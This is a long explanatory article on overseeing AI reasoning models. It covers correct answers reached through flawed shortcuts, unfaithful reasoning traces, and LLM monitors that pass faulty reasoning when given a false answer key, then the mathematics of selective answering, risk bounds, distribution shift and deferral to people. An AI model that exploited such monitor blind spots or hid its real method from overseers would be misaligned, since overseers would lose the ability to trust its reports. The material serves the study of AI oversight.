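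They also told three strong models to derive their answers rigorously or decline to answer. Under the strictest prompt, overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of questions answered correctly without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost correct answers had relied on shortcuts.

Rates for weaker models can be far higher. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, all now superseded. That study relied on an automatic score, which may explain some of the difference from Yeadon and colleagues' 16%.

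### Monitors that check the answer instead of the argument

Experts are too slow and expensive to read every trace, so researchers have proposed using other models as monitors. Yeadon and colleagues gave their 237 traces to eight monitors, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each monitor had to decide whether a trace contained an error and, if so, name the first faulty step. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty traces a monitor flags and the share of clean traces it passes. A monitor that guessed at random would score about 0.5 on this measure.

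Without the correct answer, the monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637. It rose to 0.712 when the prompt included the answer as an unverified suggestion, and to 0.796 when the prompt described it as known to be correct. This rise does not necessarily mean that the answer helps monitors check reasoning, because a program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every trace with a wrong final answer would score 0.888. It would catch the 83 traces with wrong answers, which are 78% of the 107 faulty ones, and pass all 130 clean traces. But it would miss all 24 false positive solutions, which reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

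The monitors' improvement was mostly of this kind. With access to the answer, they flagged a share of wrong-answer traces that was 30 percentage points higher. For the 24 false positive solutions, the share fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. These cases give no evidence of a gain and are too few to establish a decline. The prompt had warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

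To test this directly, the researchers took 82 traces with wrong answers and, without changing the traces, gave seven monitors an answer key that listed each wrong answer as correct. They flagged the traces at a rate 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces without a key and 19% with the false key. In 177 cases, a monitor without a key had found the exact step where the reasoning went wrong. With the false key, the monitors passed the trace as free of errors in 98 of these cases.

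The reverse also happened. When the researchers gave monitors a clean trace with a wrong answer certified as correct, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the reference labels showed no error.

Trusting an answer key is reasonable if the key is reliable, because written reasoning that reaches the right answer is more likely to be sound. But answer keys are often wrong. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that reproduces one of these answers will look correct to a monitor that has the key.

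An overseer who gives a monitor the answer key during testing will therefore probably overestimate it, because the monitor will have no key in normal use. A fair test withholds the key, reports false positive solutions separately from wrong answers, and checks whether the monitor finds the faulty step. Without a key, the eight monitors found the exact step in only 26% of the faulty traces. Their balanced accuracy also varied widely. Fable 5 scored 0.844, while DeepSeek's V4-Flash scored 0.525 because it flagged almost everything. The errors were unintentional, so the results do not show how monitors would perform against a model that was trying to hide something.

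Withholding the key does not fully solve the problem, because a trace contains its own conclusion. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) edited 720 correct mathematics solutions in several ways. The table shows how often three open monitors accepted the edited solutions.

| Edit | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
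| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer put in wherever the right one appeared | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the trace made no measurable difference. The monitors may have treated it as a typing error, but that would not explain why two of the three accepted a wrong answer more often when it appeared throughout the trace, which corrupts more of the reasoning. They seem to have been checking mainly whether the conclusion matched the text before it. None of the three is a leading company's best model, and the test covered only mathematics.

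Monitors also accept reasoning with missing steps. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models acting as judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which a necessary calculation had been deleted. Passing these solutions is defensible, because the judges were asked whether the answer follows, and a reader can often fill in the missing step.

A weak monitor may have particular trouble with a strong model's reasoning traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two very small models the first part of a trace from one of twelve larger open models and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was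 among the most accurate and ranked first. In mathematics and logic, helpfulness partly predicted how well weak monitors could verify the traces.

Nobody outside the companies that make the strongest models can run such tests on them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. Roytburg and colleagues excluded these companies' proprietary models because customers receive only summaries of the traces.

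### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A sound argument is useful whether or not the model relied on it. But a reasoning trace records how the model reached its answer only if the answer depends on the contents of the trace. Several experiments suggest that answers often do not depend on the trace in this way.

Quanta Magazine describes three audits of models' written reasoning. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that a string of dots could work as well as a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Also in 2025, a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal causal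 effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

Despite these findings, traces are useful, since models do much worse when they have to answer immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that performance barely changed when all the words were removed from the chains of thought, leaving only numbers and symbols. It concludes that a chain mainly stores intermediate results, as a program stores values in variables. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly proposes that the text carries the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that its meaning in English may not matter. Dots cannot store results in this way, so the benefit in the experiment with dots must have come from something else, probably the extra computation that a model does for each additional token.

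If this is right, the numbers in a trace are better evidence of what the model did than the sentences around them. An overseer also can't assume that a step led to the answer, whether the step is flawed or sensible.

Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts whether reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful traces. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) in Kambhampati's group looked for effects on the text itself. They rewarded a model with only half a billion weights for correct answers to school arithmetic problems. After this training, more of its correct answers came with steps in which GPT-4o found no errors. The researchers warn that steps can fit together locally without forming a valid proof. Their evidence is thin, because GPT-4o classified only 57.8% of a test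 set of errors correctly and both models are long superseded.

### Changing the question

An overseer can also learn about a model's method without seeing or trusting the trace, by changing the problem and checking whether the method still works. Adding composites to a test of prime numbers exposed GPT-4's default answer, and changing six rounds to seven would have exposed the miscounting in the reflection problem.

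Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute examined visual puzzles that resemble analogies. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models did very well on this carefully designed benchmark, but did so by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve puzzles that require the same idea but don't allow such shortcuts.

Models also tend to take more shortcuts on harder problems. In Ren and colleagues' data, the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Counting only the strongest model in each family, the rates were 16.1% for competition problems and 26.3% for Humanity's Last Exam. An overseer who audits a model's reasoning only on easy cases will therefore see few of the shortcuts it takes on hard ones. Other factors matter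 too, since one of the hardest physics benchmarks had the lowest rate. Ren and colleagues suggest that its answers, which are formulas, may be harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

The best-known result of this kind comes from "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple. According to Quanta Magazine, the paper reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

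*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse in accuracy but explains it differently. The researchers asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle and shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline matched a formula for how small random errors accumulate. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' reasoning had not failed.

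A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will then solve seven disks (127 moves) without a mistake 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks (4,095 moves) only 2% of the time, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Other kinds of failure might produce a similar curve, so a good fit does not prove that this is the cause.

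The right remedy depends on the cause of the errors. If they are random slips, software can check each move against the rules, and the model can try again after an illegal one. If the model has no general method for long puzzles, trying again will not help. In both cases, the overseer should not assume that success on short problems will carry over to long ones.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. He thinks models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the tests. Quanta Magazine does not cite a published retest confirming his claim about newer models, and Apple did not make its researchers available to respond.

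### The dispute over what the models are doing

Everyone in this dispute accepts that reasoning models work, but they disagree about how the models succeed and whether that matters. Kambhampati called OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem a sign of "wondrous times". Mitchell began by telling Quanta Magazine that AI reasoning improves results, and added that much of the text in a reasoning trace can be removed.

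Kambhampati's hypothesis is that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. A model has absorbed a huge number of examples of written reasoning. Writing a trace makes it more likely to retrieve suitable pieces and combine them into a plausible solution, much as muttering can jog a person's memory. The words in the trace may hardly matter. He thinks that models mostly do not learn the general algorithm for a task, so they can follow a procedure only up to some limit, and that the Apple paper exposed this limit. Newer models have raised it, but unevenly. This would explain why progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, where developers can check results automatically and reward the steps that led to them. He also points out that ordinary software often guides and verifies the models' output,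 so their success is partly due to that software.

Bubeck says that the model reasons as a human would. He pointed to the unit distance proof and said OpenAI had released the chain of thought for it. OpenAI actually released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. A reader can check the mathematics in such a summary, but it is poor evidence of how the model found the proof. Bubeck also argues more generally that what models can do is a better subject than how they do it, and this argument does not depend on the chain of thought.

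Most of the causal tests used small, open or older models, which favours Bubeck. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about such models may not apply to the newest ones. Yeadon and colleagues' results also favour his view, since GPT-5.5 and two comparable models nearly always gave a valid argument when they reached a correct answer. But those results are compatible with Kambhampati's account too, because a model that is good at retrieving and combining pieces of reasoning could write a valid argument.

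Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably and thinks it is unimportant whether anyone calls that reasoning. An overseer can test for reliability without settling whether models reason, by giving the model longer and altered versions of problems whose answers are known. Such testing is much harder in fields where nobody can readily verify the results. Models' success in mathematics should carry over to those fields if they have learned to reason in general, but it may not if they retrieve and combine what training has rewarded.

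## The mathematics of answering only when confident

An overseer who can neither check an answer nor rely on the system's stated reasoning may still be able to get the system to decline doubtful cases. The theory of selective prediction covers how confident a system should be before it answers, and how many labelled examples an overseer needs to guarantee a maximum error rate. These guarantees depend on future inputs resembling those examples, and it is hard to know whether they will when nobody has identified which kinds of input make the system fail.

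### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective system as a pair of functions. The predictor f turns an input x into an answer f(x). The selection function g turns the same input into 1 or 0. When g(x) = 1 the system gives its answer, and when g(x) = 0 it returns "don't know". Two quantities describe how well the pair performs:

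- Coverage is φ = E[g(x)], the share of inputs that the system answers.
- Selective risk is R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, the error rate among the inputs it answers.

Here E is the average over all the inputs the system will receive, y is the right answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the system receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. The 200 questions it declined do not affect the risk, even if it would have got most of them right.

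In practice, g compares a confidence score with a threshold. The score may be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. The trade-off depends only on how the score ranks the inputs, so halving every score changes nothing if the overseer also halves the threshold. A poorly calibrated score can still be useful if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The remainder in the Fermat test fails this requirement because it is 1 for both 337 and 341.

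### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the best threshold for answering in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and c for abstaining. If the system has probability p of being right about an input, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c.

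For c = 0.05, one error is as bad as 20 abstentions, and the system should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is at least 95%. At p = 0.97, the expected loss from answering is 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 loss from abstaining. At p = 0.90, the expected loss from answering is 0.10, so the system should abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, not the exact value of p.

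Exams with negative marking work the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence level t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.95 the deduction is 19 points. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − 19(1 − p) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 0.95, so this is Chow's rule with c = 0.05 on another scale. Ordinary marking deducts nothing for mistakes, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

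The costs can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where nobody can easily price an unnecessary handover against a crash. An overseer may find it easier to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or to fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer when the expected error on an input is below some threshold. (Inputs exactly at the threshold may need a random choice.)

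The thresholds can be quite different, though. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the system has a 1% chance of error on each of 600, a 4% chance on each of 200 and a 12% chance on each of the last 200. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.05, it answers the first 800 and makes about 14 errors, a selective risk of 1.75%. An overseer who only requires a selective risk of at most 5% can let it answer everything, since the 38 expected errors are 3.8% of 1,000. The system then answers 200 questions on which it has a 12% chance of being wrong, because its low error rate on the easier questions keeps the average below 5%.

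All of this assumes that the system's confidence equals its true chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are estimated with errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A language model's stated confidence is also an estimate, and abstention benchmarks measure how good it is.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

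An overseer can use the score only to rank answers, then measure the error rate above a threshold instead of relying on the stated probabilities. This requires a calibration set, which is a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, with correct answers supplied by someone who can find them.

Suppose the overseer picks a threshold in advance, and the system answers 300 of the calibration questions without an error. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were b, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be (1 − b)^300. This chance is 5% when b is 0.99%, so the overseer can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if many overseers each drew their own sample and computed a bound this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate.

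When there are errors in the sample, the same reasoning gives a longer formula. For k errors among m accepted answers, the upper bound is the value of b at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors equals δ, the risk of a false guarantee that the overseer will tolerate:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. One error in 300 accepted answers raises the 95% bound on the error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. Small error rates take many examples to establish. Even with no errors, the overseer needs about 3,000 accepted answers for a bound of 0.1%, and would need about 150,000 to certify the Fermat test's rate of one wrong "prime" verdict in 50,000.

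The calculation is valid for one threshold chosen beforehand. An overseer who tries 20 thresholds on the same data and keeps the most permissive one that passes has 20 chances to be misled by luck. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and if these chances were independent, at least one bound would be too low 64% of the time. They are not, because the thresholds accept overlapping sets of answers, but a simple correction works regardless. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the overseer divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence. The bound from 300 answers without an error then rises to 2.0%, and keeping it at 1% requires about 600 answers without an error.

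Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce this penalty by testing fewer thresholds. They sort m labelled examples by confidence and repeatedly halve the range in which the best threshold can lie, so they test about log₂ m thresholds (13 for 5,000 examples) and divide δ by that number. They applied the method to a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. With a target risk of 1% and δ = 0.001, the network answered on 79% of the photographs in a separate test set and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

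The selection clearly worked, but the reported guarantee looks too strong. The network made about 31 errors on the roughly 3,900 calibration examples it accepted. The reported upper bound on the error rate is 0.99%, but the paper's own formula gives about 1.3% at 99.9% confidence, and 1.5% after correcting for 13 thresholds.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) adapts the approach to question-answering language models. The method works with any uncertainty score. The overseer lists K thresholds before looking at the results, computes an upper bound on the error rate for each with δ/K, and uses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. In tests on seven language models, it kept the error rate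 within the target.

Dong and Shinnou offer either the exact formula above or a simpler one called Hoeffding's bound, which is much looser for small error rates. For 300 answers without an error, Hoeffding's bound puts the error rate at no more than 7.1%, while the exact formula gives 1.0%. The pseudocode in their paper leaves out the division by K and takes its thresholds from the calibration data, so their theorem does not apply if an overseer copies it as printed.

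The guarantee limits only how often the system's answers disagree with the answer key, which may itself be wrong, as Yeadon and colleagues found.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction, which comes from a different line of work, usually produces a range or set of answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Suppose the doctor has 99 past patients whom the prediction model has not seen, and ranks them by the size of the model's error. The next patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error. The doctor can use that past error as the margin on either side of the prediction. The 95% chance holds however bad the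 model is, although a bad model gives a wide range.

Conformal risk control extends the idea from ranges to other losses, including the loss from giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But it may control a different quantity from the one an overseer has in mind. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that conformal abstention limits the probability that an input leads to a wrong answer, counting abstentions as harmless. A system that answers 10% of its questions and gets half of those wrong gives a wrong answer to 5% of all questions. It meets a 5% target, but its selective risk, which is what matters to people who act on its answers, is 50%.

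The conformal guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the overseer might have drawn. Dong and Shinnou's method instead gives a threshold that is safe with high probability for the set the overseer actually drew.

All these methods require the calibration examples and future inputs to be exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to appear in any order. Random sampling from a stable source satisfies this. Dong and Shinnou add that the model and its settings must also stay the same, so the guarantee would no longer hold after an update like the one that changed GPT-4's default answer about primes.

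### When confidence does not track the failure boundary

Suppose a system relies on a heuristic that works on most inputs but fails in a hard region. It is wrong 50% of the time in that region and 0.1% of the time elsewhere, and its confidence scores are distributed in the same way in both. At first, 2% of inputs fall in the hard region. Whatever the threshold, the same mixture remains among the answered inputs, and the selective risk is

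0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.011, or 1.1%.

An overseer who tests 3,000 accepted answers will find about 33 errors and can correctly certify, with 95% confidence, that the selective risk is below 1.5%. Then the users change, and 20% of inputs fall in the hard region. The selective risk becomes

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.101, or 10.1%.

The system has not changed, and it is as accurate as before within each region. It answers the same share of questions with the same spread of confidence scores, so the overseer gets no warning without checking answers. Raising the threshold does not help, because it removes easy and hard inputs in equal proportion.

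A score that recognises most of the hard region greatly limits the rise in selective risk when that region grows. Suppose the system abstains on 90% of hard inputs and answers the rest, along with all other inputs. When the region holds 2% of inputs, coverage is 98.2% and selective risk is 0.2%. When it grows to 20%, the risk rises only to 1.3%, and coverage falls to 82%, a drop any overseer would notice. The warning sign that Baeumel and colleagues found for addition in small models could serve as such a score, but most heuristics inside language models have no known sign of this kind.

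### Average guarantees and guarantees for groups

The overseer's 1.5% bound was an average over all answered inputs, so the error rate in one region could still have been 50%. Barber and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. A method could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right often enough for older ones, so the average is no help to a young patient.

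Ideally the guarantee would hold for each input separately, but earlier work that Barber and colleagues review shows that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data. Any method with this guarantee for predictions of a quantity such as blood pressure would have to give ranges of infinite average length, except for particular inputs that come up repeatedly. This is because a new input has almost certainly never appeared among the examples, and similar inputs are informative only if the error rate changes smoothly from one to the next. At a failure boundary, the error rate may change abruptly. For example, the Fermat test is right about 339 and wrong about 341, the next odd number.

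A weaker aim is to protect every group above a certain size without listing the groups. Suppose an overseer wants an error rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of answered inputs. If the system were wrong on more than 5% of such a group, those errors alone would be more than 0.5% of all answers. Keeping the overall error rate at or below 0.5% therefore protects all these groups at once, but certifying that rate takes a much larger sample. If the sample contains no errors, 59 accepted answers are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, while certifying 0.5% takes 598. Protecting groups as small as 2% of answered inputs means certifying 0.1%, which takes almost 3,000.

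Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction ranges, no method can do essentially better than this crude solution if it must protect every possible group of a given size. They also showed that a method can do better if the overseer restricts the groups in advance, for example to patients who resemble each other, but the improvement shrinks as the variety of allowed groups grows.

The simplest restriction is a short list of named groups, such as types of question or age bands, with a separate threshold for each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) belongs to this line of work. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence in all ten results together, takes 528 accepted answers without an error in every group, or 5,280 in total. The guarantee still holds if the mix of groups changes,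 because a system that is wrong on at most 1% of every group is wrong on at most 1% of any combination of them. It doesn't cover changes within a group, so a set of hard cases spread across all ten groups can still grow unnoticed.

### Selective answering on unfamiliar data

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a model on questions unlike those in its training data. They trained BERT, a small language model of that period, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out a phrase. It correctly answered 81% of new questions from the same collection, but only 18% to 48% of those from five other collections, which included news articles and trivia. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar material and 45% of the time on the rest. A confidence threshold that looked cautious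 when tested on familiar material therefore let through too many wrong answers about unfamiliar passages.

They added a separate program, called a calibrator, that predicts whether the model's answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on familiar questions and on questions from one of the other collections, then tested it on an equal mix of familiar questions and questions from a collection it had never seen. At 80% accuracy on the questions answered, the calibrator allowed the model to answer 56% of all questions, compared with 48% using the model's own probability. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%. Most of the gain came from having a calibrator at all, since one trained only on familiar questions reached 54%.

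These coverage figures also depend on knowing the threshold that gives 80% accuracy on the mixed test, and finding it requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar questions. The gains may not carry over to other tasks either. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) found that no existing method consistently and considerably beat using the model's highest probability as the confidence score across familiar, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult inputs.

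Terven and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on Qwen3-14B, a much more capable open model. They trained a copy of it to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and calibrated these judgements on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The system answered only if its estimated chance of being right was above a threshold, set at 65% in one condition and 85% in the other. Across the two conditions combined, it answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. With the same calibration, it answered 9.5% of questions from another collection, NQ-Open, and got 43.0% of those wrong. At the 85% threshold, at most 15% of answers should have been wrong. The actual figures were 11.3% on TriviaQA and 33.8% on NQ-Open.

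The system scored slightly worse on NQ-Open than one that always abstains, under the researchers' rule that penalises errors more heavily at higher thresholds. Some of this is due to the grading, which counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed answer. A partial human review found 19 correct NQ-Open answers that the grading had rejected. Correcting these brought the score so close to zero, the score for always abstaining, that the difference could be chance. The drop in coverage would have alerted an overseer that something had changed, but it did not keep the error rate within the limit.

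### Detecting shift and recalibrating

Kamath and colleagues argue that abstaining on all unfamiliar inputs is too cautious, because their model still got 40% to 50% right on most of the unfamiliar collections. Monitoring inputs also works only if the overseer tracks a feature related to where the model fails. In the example of the growing hard region, the confidence scores never change. Other features of the inputs might, but an overseer who has not located the failure boundary does not know which ones to track.

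Rechecking a random sample of answers avoids this problem. If the selective risk is 1.1%, a sample of 100 answers contains about one error, and if it is 10.1%, about ten. An overseer who raises an alarm at four or more errors will raise a false one in under 3% of samples before the shift and miss the shift in under 1% of samples after it. Rechecking requires someone who can find the right answers, and the system keeps making errors until the next check. Detecting much smaller changes requires far larger samples.

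If the mix of inputs has changed but the right answer to each input has not, the overseer may be able to reuse old examples. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) deals with selective risk under it. A standard method weights each calibration example by the new frequency of its kind divided by the old frequency. When the hard region grows from 2% to 20% of inputs, each hard example counts ten times and each easy one about 0.82 times, and the reweighted estimate of the risk is the correct 10.1%. But the overseer can only apply these weights if they can recognise the hard examples as a distinct kind.

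In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict when forecasts of economic and tourism figures would be badly wrong. Its rankings got worse on a new collection of data, but largely recovered after they adapted it using 30% of that collection's data points. That is a lot of labelled data. Forecasters can get labels by waiting for the outcome, which someone checking a language model usually cannot do.

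Recalibration restores the guarantee for the new mix of inputs, but it can't make an uninformative score useful. Given a target of 2% and fresh data from the period when 20% of inputs are hard, Dong and Shinnou's method would almost always report that the target is unattainable. The overseer would then know to use another policy, such as passing the work to an exact tool or a person.

### Deferring to a person

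Chow's rule treats abstention as having a fixed cost. If someone else handles the declined cases, the cost depends on how well that person does. Work on learning to defer, including a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, replaces the fixed cost with the person's own expected error. If the model's chance of being wrong about input x is m(x), the person's is h(x), and consulting the person costs k on a scale where an error costs 1, the system should defer when

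m(x) > h(x) + k.

If k = 0.02 and the model has a 15% chance of error and the person 5%, the system should defer, because 15% is more than 5% + 2%. If the model has a 30% chance of error and the person 40%, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the model has only a 4% chance of error but the person has 1%, the system should still defer, because 4% is more than 1% + 2%. Low model confidence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deferring.

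Many practical systems use a simpler rule. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a language model stop partway through its reasoning when its estimated chance of success falls below the value of the fallback, which may be a human expert or a stronger model. They estimate this chance with a small network that reads the model's internal activations. On mathematical olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it stopped early on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested. But the rule uses a single value for the fallback, so it treats the fallback as equally good at every problem.

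In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. The right decision in their training data depends only on whether the model can solve the problem itself, not on whether the stronger system can. A model can delegate about the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Training can also damage the ability the model is supposed to judge. Models trained only to output the decision kept about a third of their original mathematical performance on average, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

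The full rule requires the person's error rate on the cases that the system would defer. The average over all cases can be misleading, because the system selects which cases to defer. Suppose a reviewer is wrong on 3% of ordinary cases and 23% of difficult ones, and one case in ten is difficult. The reviewer's average error rate is 5%. If the model is wrong on 15% of difficult cases, a rule that compares this with the reviewer's average will defer all of them and raise the error rate on them from 15% to 23%.

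The rule also assumes that the reviewer's error rate stays the same when the system is introduced. That rate may change if the reviewer has more cases to handle, sees only hard ones, or sees the model's answer first. Experiments on human reviewers test some of these effects. An overseer who can send only 100 cases a day to a person should choose those where the person improves most on the model. A case where the model has a 20% chance of error and the person 2% should come before one with chances of 40% and 35%.

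Deferral also fails when the model's estimate of its own error doesn't distinguish the inputs it often gets wrong from the rest. In the example where 2% of inputs are hard, the system's best estimate is a 1.1% chance of error on every input. A reviewer with a 5% error rate on all inputs looks worse than the model, so the system never defers, even though the reviewer would cut the error rate on the hard inputs from 50% to 5%.

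## Benchmarks of whether models know when to decline

Selective answering and deferral both need a score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. There are five main ways to get such a score from a language model. A hypothetical model that identifies primes using only the base-2 Fermat test can show how each one performs when a heuristic fails consistently. This model wrongly calls 341 prime every time.

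### Five sources of a confidence score

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so a long answer does not score lower just for having more tokens. The imaginary model would give "prime" a probability near 1 for 341, as it does for 337.

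An overseer can also ask the model how confident it is. In one version, P(True), the overseer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the scores of the tokens "True" and "False". The raw confidence figure can be far too high. When Terven and colleagues used P(True) instead of their trained selector, Qwen3-14B answered 71.0% of the TriviaQA questions across the same two thresholds, 65% and 85%, and got 35.7% of those wrong. After they rescaled the scores using 500 labelled questions, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. Rescaling did not change how the answers ranked, and a randomly chosen right answer still scored above a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time. The imaginary model would check 341 by running the same test again, and would report high confidence.

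Agreement among repeated answers is a third source. The overseer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and sees how often the answers match. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and computing −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven answers out of ten give one date and three give another, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0. This works well for errors that involve chance. A model that picks the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 at random, as the lookahead rule does, will soon give different answers. The method misses errors that repeat, such as the Fermat test's wrong result for 341, which is the same every time and so has an entropy of 0.

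The fourth source is a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer is right. Davidov and colleagues, for example, used one to stop unpromising reasoning early. On olympiad problems, their version of Qwen2.5 was right 43% of the time when it answered every problem. When it abstained on nine in ten, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the best alternative. But a probe needs labelled mistakes to learn from, and the imaginary model's verdicts for numbers below 341 contain none.

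Finally, a second model can challenge the answer. It would catch the error on 341 if it tried dividing by 11, but not if it also relied on the Fermat test.

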